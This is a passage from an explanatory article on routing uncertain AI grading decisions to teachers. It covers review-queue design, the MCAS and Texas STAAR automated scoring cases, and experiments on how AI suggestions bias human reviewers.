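These losses follow from the design, because a student has to fail both tests to get help. White and Schatschneider (2024), in *A Simulation Study of Correlation and Classification in Universal Screening*, give a common recommendation for screening tests: a sensitivity of at least 0.9 and a specificity of at least 0.8. In a group of 200 students, 40 of them with reading difficulties, a test that just meets these minimums flags 36 of the 40 students with difficulties and 32 of the 160 without. If the flagged students then take a second test that is equally accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it flags about 32 of the 36 with difficulties and about 6 of the 32 without. False alarms fall from 32 to about 6, but missed students rise from 4 to about 8.

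Real tests are often less sensitive. *The Criterion-Related Validity and Classification Accuracy of Computer Adaptive Testing on Reading* combines 32 studies and reports an overall sensitivity of 0.70 for adaptive reading tests. If two such tests made unrelated mistakes and both had to flag a student, they would find only 49% of students with difficulties.

A more lenient cutoff at each stage can limit the loss. Forcht and Van Norman got better results from cutoffs fitted to their own sample than from any other method. The National Center on Improving Literacy's *Direct vs Multigate* (2026) summarizes work with fourth- and fifth-graders by VanMeveren and colleagues, who concluded that a second test can improve identification, though schools have to weigh the time and cost.

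A fallback diagnostic can avoid part of this problem. In gating, the second test can only clear students the first test flagged. With a fallback diagnostic, the extra question can move an uncertain prediction near 50% either way, revealing a difficulty or ruling one out. Neither method rechecks a student whom the first stage confidently but wrongly cleared.

### Students who practise without progress

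More questions are least useful to a student who has already answered many on the same skill without improving. Researchers call this wheel spinning, after a car stuck in mud. Beck and Gong, who introduced the term, count a student as wheel spinning if she doesn't get three answers in a row right in her first 10 attempts at a skill. According to Global Learning Council's summary of their work, *Wheel Spinning*, such a student may never master the skill unless an instructor tries something else.

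EdSurge's *Persistence Is Not Always Productive* (2019) warns that repeated mistakes can become habits and that students who try without improving may become less willing to persist. *Early Detection of Wheel-Spinning in Cognitive Tutors* also lists frustration and dropping out as risks of late detection. These harms are plausible, but wheel spinning is defined only by a student's failure to master the skill, so identifying it doesn't show that the extra questions made her worse off.

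Zhang and colleagues compared Beck and Gong's definition of wheel spinning with one that extends predictive stability, using data from two algebra units and a geometry tutor. Under the second definition, a student is wheel spinning if the prediction has settled and her chance of success isn't close to its maximum. Beck and Gong's definition classified 6.6%, 0.56% and 10.2% of student-skill pairs as wheel spinning, compared with 24.2%, 2.2% and 13.2% for the other. Only 14% to 42% of the pairs that met at least one definition met both.

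Each definition can mislabel students. Predictive stability sometimes led to stopping after a run of early mistakes by a student who later mastered the skill. Three right answers in a row can come from luck. A student with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly has a 51% chance of such a run in 10 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how early software could detect wheel-spinning. By the fourth step, their random forest found 63.5% of cases under Beck and Gong's definition, and 77.2% of its warnings were correct. Under the other definition, it found 81.4%, and 90.8% of its warnings were correct. A much simpler model, using only the percentage of right answers so far, found 77.1% under that definition, and 93.5% of its warnings were correct. A platform could therefore run a basic check without a complex model.

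Detection was much worse before the fourth step. Under Beck and Gong's definition, almost every model found fewer than 20% of cases in the first three steps, and fewer than 20% of its warnings were correct. A three-question diagnostic is therefore too short to detect wheel spinning by itself. The system should check the student's earlier attempts at the skill before asking more questions.

### Where another question doesn't help

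Leo can add fractions, but he is bored and clicks answers without reading them. He gets about 25% right, the same as a student who can't add fractions and is guessing. A test capped at three questions would classify him as a non-master 84% of the time, and asking more questions would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong result. *Uncertainty-aware Knowledge Tracing* treats guessing and careless errors as chance, but Leo's guessing won't average out, because it will continue until something changes his behaviour. Very fast answers can reveal this kind of guessing, and a system that detects them should discard them and alert the teacher.

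Mateus can add fractions too, but he is still learning English, and the questions are word problems about sharing cakes. Suppose he gets 30% of them right, compared with 25% for a student who lacks the skill. Each answer then carries about 0.002 bits of information about whether he has the skill, compared with 0.34 in the ordinary case. The system treats his answers like any other student's, because it assumes that a student with the skill gets 90% right. Asking for the same sum in plain numbers would help. If he gets that right and keeps missing the word problems, the trouble is probably the language, and a teacher can check by reading one aloud with him.

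If the model can't tell whether an essay deserves 14 marks or 17, asking the student another question won't settle the grade. Her answer might show what she understands about the causes of a war, but it can't change what she wrote or how the rubric applies to it, so someone has to read the essay. A teacher might reasonably let a student explain a vague phrase in a short homework answer, but in an exam that would give her a second chance that other students didn't get.

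The uncertainty in predicting Owen's answers comes mostly from chance. If his 81st fractions answer is right, his success rate rises only from 50% to 50.6%, so a system should not give him a diagnostic. A system that triggers diagnostics by variance or BALD instead of total entropy would leave him out. He may still need a teacher, because he has answered 80 questions without getting better at fractions.

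### Which should come first

Asking first saves effort only if the questions settle enough cases. Let $q$ be the average cost of the questions, $r$ the cost of the teacher's review and $s$ the share of cases that the questions settle. Asking first costs $q+(1-s)r$, since the teacher still sees the unsettled cases, and going straight to the teacher costs $r$. If both routes are equally accurate, asking first is cheaper when

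$$q < s\,r$$

With a cap of three, the average is about 2.3 questions and $s$ is 87%. Suppose each question takes the student a minute. If the teacher would need a five-minute conversation to learn the same thing, asking first saves time, since 2.3 minutes is less than 87% of five minutes, or about 4.4. If the teacher could tell from a two-minute look at the student's working, asking first doesn't save time, unless the school values a teacher's minute more than a student's. Asking first can also shorten the wait, because the student can answer immediately but the teacher may not reach the case until the next day.

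A sensible order would be the following, though nobody has tested it in a classroom.

1. If the prediction is a grade for finished work, send it to the teacher.

2. If the student has made four or more attempts at the skill without progress, is answering too fast to have read the questions, or may be struggling with the language, go to the teacher first.

3. If the uncertainty is mostly chance, use neither. Keep the prediction at 50% and choose a next activity that would suit the student either way.

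4. Otherwise, ask the most informative question available, and stop at a clear result or after three questions.

5. If the answers are still mixed, or if the result would move the student to a lower group, use both: send the case to the teacher along with the questions, the options the student chose and the time she took.

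## How a review queue is designed

A review queue holds deferred cases until a teacher decides them. Its designer has to choose what the teacher sees for each case, which cases come first, which appear together, and what happens to those the teacher doesn't reach in time.

### What an entry contains

To review a deferred grade, the teacher needs the question, the student's answer, the rubric and the reason for deferral. Suppose the answer is "The spoon steals the warmth from your fingers quicker", and the rubric gives one mark for heat leaving the hand and one for metal conducting faster. If the reason is that the model rated 1 mark and 2 marks about equally likely, the teacher can go straight to checking whether "quicker" earns the second mark. If the reason is that the answer contains many words absent from the model's training data, she might first look for spelling mistakes or another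 language. She couldn't tell which to check from a confidence score of 58% alone.

The University of Zurich's *Grading Platform* helps graders read answers by colouring the passages that relate to each rubric criterion and by turning typed mathematics such as "sqrt(4)" into standard notation, while keeping the original visible. It never shows graders the AI's grades, so as not to sway them.

To review a deferred prediction about a student's knowledge, a teacher needs to see the student's recent questions, chosen options and response times, and the result of any fallback diagnostic, because the prediction doesn't come with an answer to read. The teacher also needs to know what depends on the prediction, such as whether the student moves on to algebra tomorrow.

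### Which entry comes first

A review queue can start with the least certain entry, the one with the highest stakes, the oldest, or the one holding up the most students. In this invented queue, each rule puts a different entry first.

| Entry | Confidence | Cost of an error | Review time | Days waiting | Students waiting | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New quiz answer | 45% | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 | 1 | 2.4 minutes |
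| Exam answer | 69% | 60 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 | 1 | 7.2 minutes |
| Old quiz answer | 60% | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 | 1 | 1.7 minutes |
| Group project | 65% | 40 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 | 4 | 2.8 minutes |

The last column uses the cost rule to order the reviews, dividing the loss each review avoids by the time it takes. For the exam answer, the AI has a 31% chance of error and the teacher 7%, so a review avoids 24% of a 60-minute loss, or 14.4 minutes. The review takes 2 minutes, which gives 7.2 minutes avoided per minute of review. A teacher who stops after six minutes avoids the most loss by reviewing the exam answer and the project, although the new quiz answer is the least certain of the four.

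Under this order, the old quiz answer may never reach the top, because new entries keep arriving above it. Sorting by age alone prevents that but puts the exam answer behind every older quiz answer. A workable compromise is to sort by loss avoided and move any entry to the front shortly before its deadline.

### Grouping answers

If the queue sorts entries individually, the teacher can be sent from a question about spoons to one about magnets and back again. If she spends 15 seconds recalling the question and rubric for each entry, she spends about 37 minutes on recall over 150 entries. If those entries cover 25 questions and she reviews all the entries for one question before starting the next, recall takes about 6 minutes. All the lecturers the University of Zurich team interviewed preferred to grade question by question instead of student by student.

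Zurich's platform also puts similar answers next to each other. The AI gives each answer a hidden score on each rubric criterion, and the platform looks for the order with the smallest total difference between neighbours. Suppose four answers score (1,1,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,0) and (0,1,1) on three criteria. In that order, the differences between neighbours add up to eight. Moving the second answer to the end cuts the total to three and puts the two answers with identical scores side by side. After grading, the platform flags human grades that don't fit the AI's groupings so that someone can look again.

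The Zurich description covers only the design and gives no results on time or accuracy. Grouping answers by similar wording is also risky. "Metal takes heat from your hand" and "metal gives heat to your hand" differ by two words but deserve different marks. A teacher who grades the whole group with one click would get one of them wrong, but might notice the difference when reading them one after the other.

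Grouping entries can conflict with priority order. Ranking whole groups by the loss avoided per minute of review keeps most of the benefit of both, as long as an urgent entry can still move ahead of its group.

### What happens at the deadline

The right deadline for a review depends on when somebody will next use the result. If Tuesday's lesson builds on Monday's quiz, a review on Wednesday is too late to change the lesson. When a student is waiting for her next question, the deadline may be less than a minute away, so the system needs a safe choice it can make without the teacher.

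Some entries will pass their deadline, and the default then decides who bears the error.

| Default | Who bears the error |
|---|---|
| The AI's grade stands | The student with a wrong grade, who may not know that nobody checked it |
| No grade until review | Every student in the queue, including those whose AI grade was right |
| Zero until review | Every student whose answer earned a mark |
| The higher of the two likeliest marks stands | Students with undeserved marks, who may move on too early, and classmates if the marks affect a ranking |
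| Another teacher reviews | The colleague, who loses time, and the student if the colleague misjudges an unfamiliar class |
| The student repeats the topic | A student who was ready to move on |
| The student moves on | A student who was not ready |

In the class where 12 of the 30 deferred grades are wrong, releasing the AI's grades gives 18 answers the right mark on time and 12 the wrong one. Withholding all 30 prevents the 12 mistakes but delays the 18 correct grades. Releasing the AI's grade with a note that no teacher has checked it is a sensible default for a weekly quiz, but withholding it is safer for an exam.

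The default also changes how likely the teacher is to open the queue. Students will ask for a missing grade but usually won't question a plausible wrong one, so if the AI's grade is released by default, a neglected queue can go unnoticed for months.

### How many entries a teacher can take

A teacher has five classes, and the system makes 150 predictions a day for each. Deferring 20% of the 750 predictions adds 150 entries to her review queue. At one minute each, they take two and a half hours. If she has 20 minutes a day, she can review 20 entries, a deferral rate of 2.7%.

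If the system keeps deferring 20%, the queue grows by 130 entries a day. With $a$ new entries and $c$ reviews per day, the backlog after $n$ days is

$$B_n = n(a-c)$$

By Friday the queue holds 650 entries, or nearly 11 hours of work. A teacher who reviews the oldest entries first has seen 100 by then, all from Monday. At that rate, she would reach the last of Friday's entries on the 38th school day, more than six weeks later. If she reviewed the newest first, some students would get a quick reply, but 130 entries a day would never get one.

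Cutting the deferral rate to exactly 2.7% produces 20 entries a day, which is all the teacher can review. If she is away for a day, 20 entries carry over, and she can't clear them while 20 more arrive every day. A rate that produces 16 entries a day leaves her four spare reviews, so she can clear the backlog from a missed day in four days.

A late review may still correct the record, but it helps the student less. After six weeks, the class has moved on from fractions, and a student who misunderstood common denominators has used the wrong method in every exercise since. A deferred prediction about her next answer has no use once she gives that answer, so the system should delete it from the queue or replace it with a current one.

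Twenty reviews can't catch many errors either. If 12% of the 750 predicted grades are wrong, as in the class example, there are 90 errors. Even if half of the 20 reviewed grades were wrong and the teacher corrected them all, 80 errors would remain. A school with so little time should keep the queue for the decisions that matter most, use fallback diagnostics where a student can settle the doubt, and rely on a grader that is accurate enough without the queue.

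### Random audit and the Massachusetts error

A queue of only low-confidence cases misses every error the AI makes with high confidence, so some of the teacher's reviews should go to a random audit of accepted grades. If she spends 4 of her 20 daily reviews this way, she checks 80 grades in 20 school days. If 5% of accepted grades are wrong, her estimate of that rate has a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points. Ten teachers pooling their checks would have 800 grades and a margin of about 1.5 points.

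The audited grades shouldn't be easy to recognise, because a teacher who knows that the system was confident may read less carefully. If all the other entries show a reason for deferral, the audited ones would stand out. The system could show the reason only after the teacher has entered a grade, but then she couldn't use it to find the doubtful point.

Massachusetts had a random check in place when its scoring went wrong in 2025. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, describes how the state test, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), is scored. In grades 3 to 8, a computer scores essays first, and trained people also score 10% of them. In grade 10, a person scores every essay in addition to the computer. Essays that the computer can't score go to a person.

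About 1,400 of 750,000 MCAS essays received wrong scores, according to the Boston.com report *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state had sent out preliminary results and was giving districts time to report problems. In mid-July, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't match her students' essays, and she told her principal and district leaders. The district's assistant superintendent reread three of the essays and found that one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

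The state's contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state says the problem was resolved in early August and describes the cause only as a temporary technical issue. It also says that one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts, which doesn't fit the total of 1,400 essays, an average of nearly 10 per district.

Nobody has explained publicly why the 10% check missed the fault. If the checkers drew one essay in ten at random, the roughly 75,000 essays that people also scored probably included about 140 of the 1,400 affected ones. But people and machines often differ by a point on essays, and 140 extra disagreements would hardly change an average over 75,000. An audit that reports only average agreement can therefore miss a fault even when its sample includes affected essays. Reviewers also need to check individual essays where the two scores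 are far apart, such as a 0 and a 6.

A random audit in a school could miss a fault this rare. It affected 0.19% of essays, so the ten teachers' 800 checks would contain one or two cases. Preliminary results helped in Massachusetts because people who knew the students' writing saw the scores while there was still time to change them.

### Texas, where hired scorers take the queue

Texas uses routing on a much larger scale for its state test, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), an automated engine first scores every written answer in English. At least 25% then go to trained, hired scorers, whose scores replace the engine's. People score all answers on the Spanish tests.

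*Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the agency's study of the reading tests, describes the steps. Cambium Assessment, which built the engine, ran the evaluation on 9.7 million answers to 16 short questions and 8 essay questions.

1. The engine gives zero to some answers under fixed rules. These include blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", essays of eight words or fewer, and essays in which at least 80% of the text matches the passage or instructions.

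2. The system sends about 10% of answers to scorers at random.

3. It sends answers with certain condition codes, which mark unusual features, to expert scorers. One code marks words that the engine didn't meet in training. Another marks odd scores, such as a high score for a very short essay.

4. It sends answers whose confidence falls in the lowest tenth. A statistical model estimates that confidence by predicting whether the engine's score will match a human's.

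The scorers don't see the engine's score. Two people score each essay, and an expert steps in if their scores differ by more than a point. A few days after testing closed, the company retrained the engine on scores from the random sample and used the new version to rescore everything. Either version could send an answer to a person, which is why low confidence accounts for more than a tenth of the total.

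| Route | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Condition code | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| No human scorer | 6,952,864 | 71.8% |

The share sent to humans ranged from 23.6% for the grade 10 essay to 37.5% for the grade 5 essay, so the workload was still uneven with a threshold set by percentile.

Answers with low confidence scores were harder to score. On short questions, the engine matched the human score for 87.1% of the random sample and 72.5% of the low-confidence answers. Two human scorers agreed on 84.8% of the random sample and 78.9% of the low-confidence answers, so people also found the latter harder. For essays, the quadratic weighted kappa between engine and human ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 in the random sample and from 0.38 to 0.76 among low-confidence essays.

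These figures also suggest that the engine's score would match a human's on roughly 90% of the short answers that no person saw, assuming low-confidence answers make up about 18% of the random sample. A person would have scored the other 10% or so differently, though another person would often have disagreed too.

The study concludes that the scoring is accurate, reliable and fair, and every question met its criteria on the full random sample. However, about a quarter of the short answers in that sample had also been used to train the final engine, so it isn't an entirely independent test. On the answers held back for testing, the match was 87.8%, but two human scorers had agreed on most of those answers, so they were probably easier to score. Results for groups of students were close to the overall results, except on one grade 10 short question, where the engine fell slightly short of the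 agreement target for boys and for students still learning English.

Reviewing answers flagged for unfamiliar words changed almost nothing. The retrained engine flagged about 65,000 of these answers, and expert scorers gave zero to between 97% and 100% of them, depending on the question. The agency is considering ending human review of these answers. Answers flagged for odd scores received a wide range of human marks, so reviewing them is a better use of experts' time.

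In the same study, many human scores hadn't come back when the company retrained the engine. Mainly for this reason, it could use only 29% of the random sample for short questions and 17% for essays. For the grade 10 essay, it had 2,515 scores out of 41,233. The agency wants to study how to get scores back faster, among other improvements.

News reports give conflicting figures for the size of the operation. The Texas Tribune reported that the agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, saving $15 million to $20 million a year. The Austin Chronicle reports that the number of scorers fell by almost 10,000, from about 15,000, with a net saving of about $9.8 million between 2023 and 2024. The savings figures may differ partly because the first was a forecast and the second a net result, but the counts of scorers can't both be right if they cover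 the same work.

### Zeros and rescoring in Texas

The engine's first use, in December 2023, led to a dispute over the number of zero scores. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, says about 8 in 10 written responses on the English II exam scored zero that autumn, compared with about a quarter in the spring round, which only people had scored. The agency replied that most students who sit the December exam are retaking it after a low score. It also pointed out that this was the first December round in which the redesigned test allowed an answer with text to score zero.

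The retake explanation doesn't fit every district. In Lewisville, where some students take the exam for the first time in December, the superintendent told The Texas Tribune that zeros had risen drastically, but she couldn't tell whether the question or the engine had caused the increase. In its March 2024 letter, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses*, the agency offered to let districts view essays that had scored zero, but they couldn't request rescores during the viewing.

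Determining whether the engine scored the December essays too harshly would require human and machine scores for the same essays; comparing two groups of students isn't enough. The Texas Education Agency published that kind of comparison for spring 2024. The engine gave fewer zeros than people did for ideas and organisation on all eight essay questions. On the grade 5 essay, people gave zero to 47% of the random sample and the engine gave zero to 38%. This is evidence that the engine wasn't too harsh in the spring, but the company had retrained that version on spring essays, so the result doesn't show whether the December version was.

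The comparison also leaves out the zeros the engine assigned under fixed rules, which covered about 10% of all spring essays and nearly 16% in grade 3. The random sample appears to have skipped them too, since it contained 8.5% of grade 3 essays, almost exactly a tenth of those not covered by the rules. So roughly 320,000 essays scored zero without any human check. Most were probably blank, copied or a few words long, but only an audit could show how many weren't. The agency's March letter states that very short and copied essays go to human scorers, while the spring study lists both as scored only by the engine. The rules may have changed between the two rounds.

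Districts can request a human rescore, and they pay $50 per test if the score doesn't change. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports 2,758 requests on reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. More than 13,300 scores went up in 2026, about one for every five requests. The engine had originally scored 58% of the tests whose scores went up, and people had scored the other 42%.

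Those shares don't show that the engine is less accurate than people. If people still score roughly a quarter to 30% of answers, human scorers account for more than their share of the raised scores. That may be because they receive the harder answers and because districts choose which tests to send. Scores changed for under 0.5% of all written reading answers, but this isn't an error rate, since nobody rescored most of the others.

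Rescoring can matter a great deal to a school, because Texas rates schools from A to F partly on these tests and can take over districts with low ratings. According to The Austin Chronicle, 38 campuses in Arlington received higher scores after rescoring, and some schools' ratings rose by a whole letter.

In the 2025–26 school year, Texas also began automatically rescoring the essay when a student's reading score is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Somerset district in KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). In the Northside district, this affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8. The rule directs reviews to the scores where one point matters most, and districts don't have to request or pay for them. But it covers only scores just below a level. A student who has just cleared a level because of a generous score isn't rechecked,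 so the remaining errors tend to favour students and raise schools' results slightly.

Districts still found scores to challenge. Somerset sent four more tests for rescoring, and three scores rose. Northside sent 60 from one campus, and three reached a higher level. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City requested 597 rescores, which changed 144 scores.

### Asking about the rule instead of the case

Thirty students' answers may all differ from the rubric in the same way. For example, they may all write "steals the warmth" where the rubric says "heat transfer". Asking the teacher once whether the phrase counts would be quicker than having her decide separately for each answer.

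Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*, present a system called GradeHITL that does this. It works in four steps.

1. A language model grades answers that already have human grades, explaining its reasoning as it goes.

2. A second prompt asks the model for questions about the rubric. It might ask what a term means, what a detail in a sample answer signifies, or how fully an answer has to express an idea. The system ranks the questions by the model's confidence in the grades that prompted them, and the least confident go to human experts first.

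3. The system tries each question and reply on a separate set of graded answers, and keeps the pairs that lead to correct grades.

4. The model studies its mistakes with the help of the most useful replies, then writes extra rules and examples to go with the rubric. It leaves the original question, key concepts and scoring rubric unchanged. The cycle then repeats.

Suppose 60 of the teacher's 150 daily entries depend on six unclear points in rubrics. Answering a question about each point, at three minutes per answer, would take 18 of her 20 minutes, whereas reviewing the 60 entries separately would take an hour. The other 90 entries would still be waiting.

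A mistaken reply affects just as many grades. If the teacher accepts "steals the warmth" without noticing that some students mean cold flowing into the hand, the system may give all of them too many marks. A new rule can also conflict with grades that students have already received, including those the system was confident in and never sent to the queue. The system should therefore regrade the whole set after each reply and show the teacher a few of the changed grades before they take effect.

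GradeHITL outperformed earlier methods on six questions that test the knowledge needed for teaching mathematics. The experiments don't isolate the value of human advice, because a language model answered the questions that the system didn't pass to people. The method also needs graded answers to find mistakes and test replies, so a teacher with a new question would have to grade some answers by hand first. Even then, an answer that is illegible or ambiguous in a way unique to it would need to go in the ordinary queue.

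## Whether teachers catch the errors sent to them

Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist who studies how teachers handle AI grades, says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that the standard reassurance about AI decisions is that a human will check them. Researchers who build AI graders offer the same reassurance. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent scored handwritten university exams about two-thirds of a mark higher on average than human graders did. Such differences matter most to students near a grade boundary, and the researchers' main protection for them is to have a person review every grade before it is recorded.

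For a review to catch an error, five things have to be true:

1. The teacher looks at the student's work, not only at the AI's grade.
2. She has the information she needs to judge it.
3. She judges it independently of the AI.
4. She is more accurate than the AI on the cases she receives.
5. She has the power and the time to change the outcome.

### Looking, knowing and being able to act

Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that an instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words on each reads and writes 85,000 words in total. If routing sends her only ten of the essays, she has 15,000 words to read, which takes an hour at 250 words a minute. If she approves all ten grades in five minutes, she hasn't read the essays. For short answers, review time is a less useful sign of whether she read them, because each takes only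 seconds to read.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Teachers may do the same, but this should be less of a problem in a review queue than under full review, because the queue consists mostly of unconfident predictions.

Teachers often know things that the AI doesn't. Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, gives this as a reason not to leave all decisions to AI (Peetz Stephens, 2026, *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing*). There is some support for this from an experiment with radiologists, in which contextual information improved performance on average but AI predictions did not (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*).

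But context doesn't always help a teacher grade an answer. If the rubric gives a mark for mentioning conduction, knowing that the student was ill last week doesn't help her decide whether he mentioned it. Being able to read his handwriting or recognising an example from her own lesson helps more.

Whether a teacher can change the outcome depends on how the school sets up the system. If a wrong grade has already moved a student to a lower group, and the teacher can edit the grade but not the placement, the student stays in the lower group even after the grade is corrected.

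### Teachers who saw a wrong grade

Anchoring occurs when a suggested number pulls a later judgment toward it. A teacher who would have given an answer 8 out of 10 may give it 6 after seeing a 5, whether a person or a machine suggested the 5. Automation bias occurs only when people use automated systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it can lead people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag.

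Few experiments have tested either effect on teachers' grades. In the largest covered here, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with an incorrect suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four of its five elements correct, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was harsh. The others saw one with only one correct element, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and half that an algorithm had. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

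The task was easier than real grading because a checklist showed which elements were correct, but the teachers' grades still differed considerably from the fair grades.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average distance from fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 marks off. When the grade was harsh, the "algorithm" label increased the distance by 0.30 marks (margin of error about 0.20) after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, which Goulas and colleagues describe as a 22% increase. The unadjusted difference was 0.20 marks, or 14%. When the grade was lenient, the label made no clear difference.

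The effect of the label is small compared with the 1.4 marks of error that remained when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh grade. Anchoring may explain much of that error, but the experiment can't show how much, because every teacher saw a suggested grade. Some teachers may have departed from the checklist for their own reasons. In their comments, teachers mentioned taking illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account.

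Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers seeing a harsh algorithm as competent. Their evidence is weak, because they asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithms whether the grading was harsh or lenient. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

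If teachers do let harsh AI grades stand more often, strong students may lose the most. According to the University of Cambridge, AI systems gave university essays several points less than human markers did when the human mark was 75, and several points more when it was 50.

A smaller experiment did include judgments made without an AI suggestion, although participants judged tutors' work instead of students'. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Everyone judged 20 examples under each of five conditions. The AI's label was wrong for 4 of the 20.

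| What people saw | Tutors wrong when the AI was wrong | Others wrong when the AI was wrong | Tutors' overall accuracy | Tutors' time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 69.6% | 6.7 seconds |
| AI label | 66.0% | 75.5% | 70.3% | 5.9 seconds |
| Label and highlighted words | 65.4% | 79.2% | 70.7% | 11.1 seconds |
| Label and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 72.6% | 10.3 seconds |
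| All three | 71.8% | 83.9% | 72.9% | 11.9 seconds |

Seeing a wrong label lowered the tutors' accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and adding written reasons lowered it further. Overall accuracy still rose a little because the AI was right on 16 of the 20 cases. These averages imply that on those 16 cases, tutors were right 75% of the time without a label and 79% with one. They would have scored 80% on all 20 cases by accepting every label, so they lost accuracy both by following wrong labels and by overriding right ones.

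Suppose a teacher reviewed the class's 30 deferred grades, 12 of them wrong, and made errors at the same rates as the tutors. She would correct about 4 of the 12 wrong grades but change about 4 of the 18 right ones to wrong. The class would end up with 18 wrong grades out of 150, the same as with no review. Real teachers with a rubric should do better than people judging praise in six seconds. But the experiment is a reason not to assume, as much of the research on routing does, that deferred cases come back correct.

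Two registered experiments may soon provide more evidence, but their registrations include no results. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) is a planned trial of 3,000 teachers. A third would grade without AI, and some of the others would get an assistant designed to be systematically harsh. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* would test how context and explanations affect teachers' use of AI grades.

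### Whether the teacher is more accurate

When the tutors in Chen and colleagues' study saw no AI label, they were wrong on about half of the cases that the AI got wrong, compared with a quarter of those it got right. The features that cause a model's errors often mislead people too, as the Texas scorers' lower agreement on low-confidence answers also suggested. Teachers may therefore be less accurate on the answers in the review queue than on ordinary ones.

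For some work, it is hard to say what a more accurate mark would be. The human markers in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) agreed poorly with each other on physics essays. When the researchers gave the AI five marked essays as examples, its average mark was 64.0, close to the human average of 66.3. They caution that a model could do this by learning the usual range of marks without learning to tell a good essay from a bad one. A teacher who changes such a model's mark from 64 to 68 may be correcting an error or only adding her own opinion.

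Vague rubrics also lead graders to disagree on shorter tasks. In interviews for *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), one economics teaching assistant said that "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution" required an explanation of why it would work, while another said that naming a solution was enough. If an answer that named a solution without explaining it were deferred, its mark would depend on which assistant reviewed it.

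### Showing or hiding the AI's answer

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested what to tell people about a deferred case. They asked 198 people recruited online to look at photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and say whether an animal was present. Each person saw 80 photographs that a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's prediction was right for half. A photograph came with the model's prediction, a message that the model had deferred, both, or neither.

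People were most accurate, at 61.9%, when a message told them only that the model had deferred. With no message, they were right 58.4% of the time. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made people concentrate harder, but they didn't measure how long people took. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy overall. It raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs that the model got right, but lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, on those that the model got wrong.

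People relied on the model most when they were unsure. When the model was right, their own judgments already tended to match its prediction, so correct predictions could improve their judgments less than wrong predictions could worsen them.

The experiments on praise and on photographs both suggest that the choice depends on how often the AI is wrong in the cases people see. If showing a right answer adds $g$ points of accuracy and showing a wrong one costs $\ell$ points, then showing the answer helps overall only when the AI's error rate $w$ is low enough:

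$$w < \frac{g}{g+\ell}$$

The limit works out at about 24% for Chen and colleagues' tutors, who saw a label without reasons, and 37% in the wildlife experiment. The class's queue, with 12 wrong grades out of 30 (40%), is above both. In Texas, the engine's score differed from the human one on 27.5% of low-confidence short answers, which is between the two limits. These limits are only calculated from results on other tasks, and teachers grading with a rubric would have their own. Still, routing deliberately raises the error rate in the queue, so the case for showing teachers the AI's grade gets weaker as routing improves.

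The same reasoning helps explain a result that seems to favour showing teachers the AI's suggestions. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they required, and became more accurate with suggestions from an AI that was right 95% of the time. The AI was wrong so rarely that following its suggestions was a good policy.

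Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact findings will hold for other data or for people with more expertise. Grading also differs from spotting a distant animal at a glance, because a teacher can reread an answer and check it against a rubric. The participants saw the deferral message on only half of the photographs, whereas every entry in a review queue would have it, so the teacher might soon stop noticing it.

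Li and colleagues nevertheless applied the finding to short physics answers. They reasoned that if graders never see the model's output, researchers can collect human grades beforehand and use them to simulate the queue. But in the wildlife experiment, the deferral message alone changed accuracy by 3.5 points, so grades collected beforehand may not match those teachers would give in a live queue.

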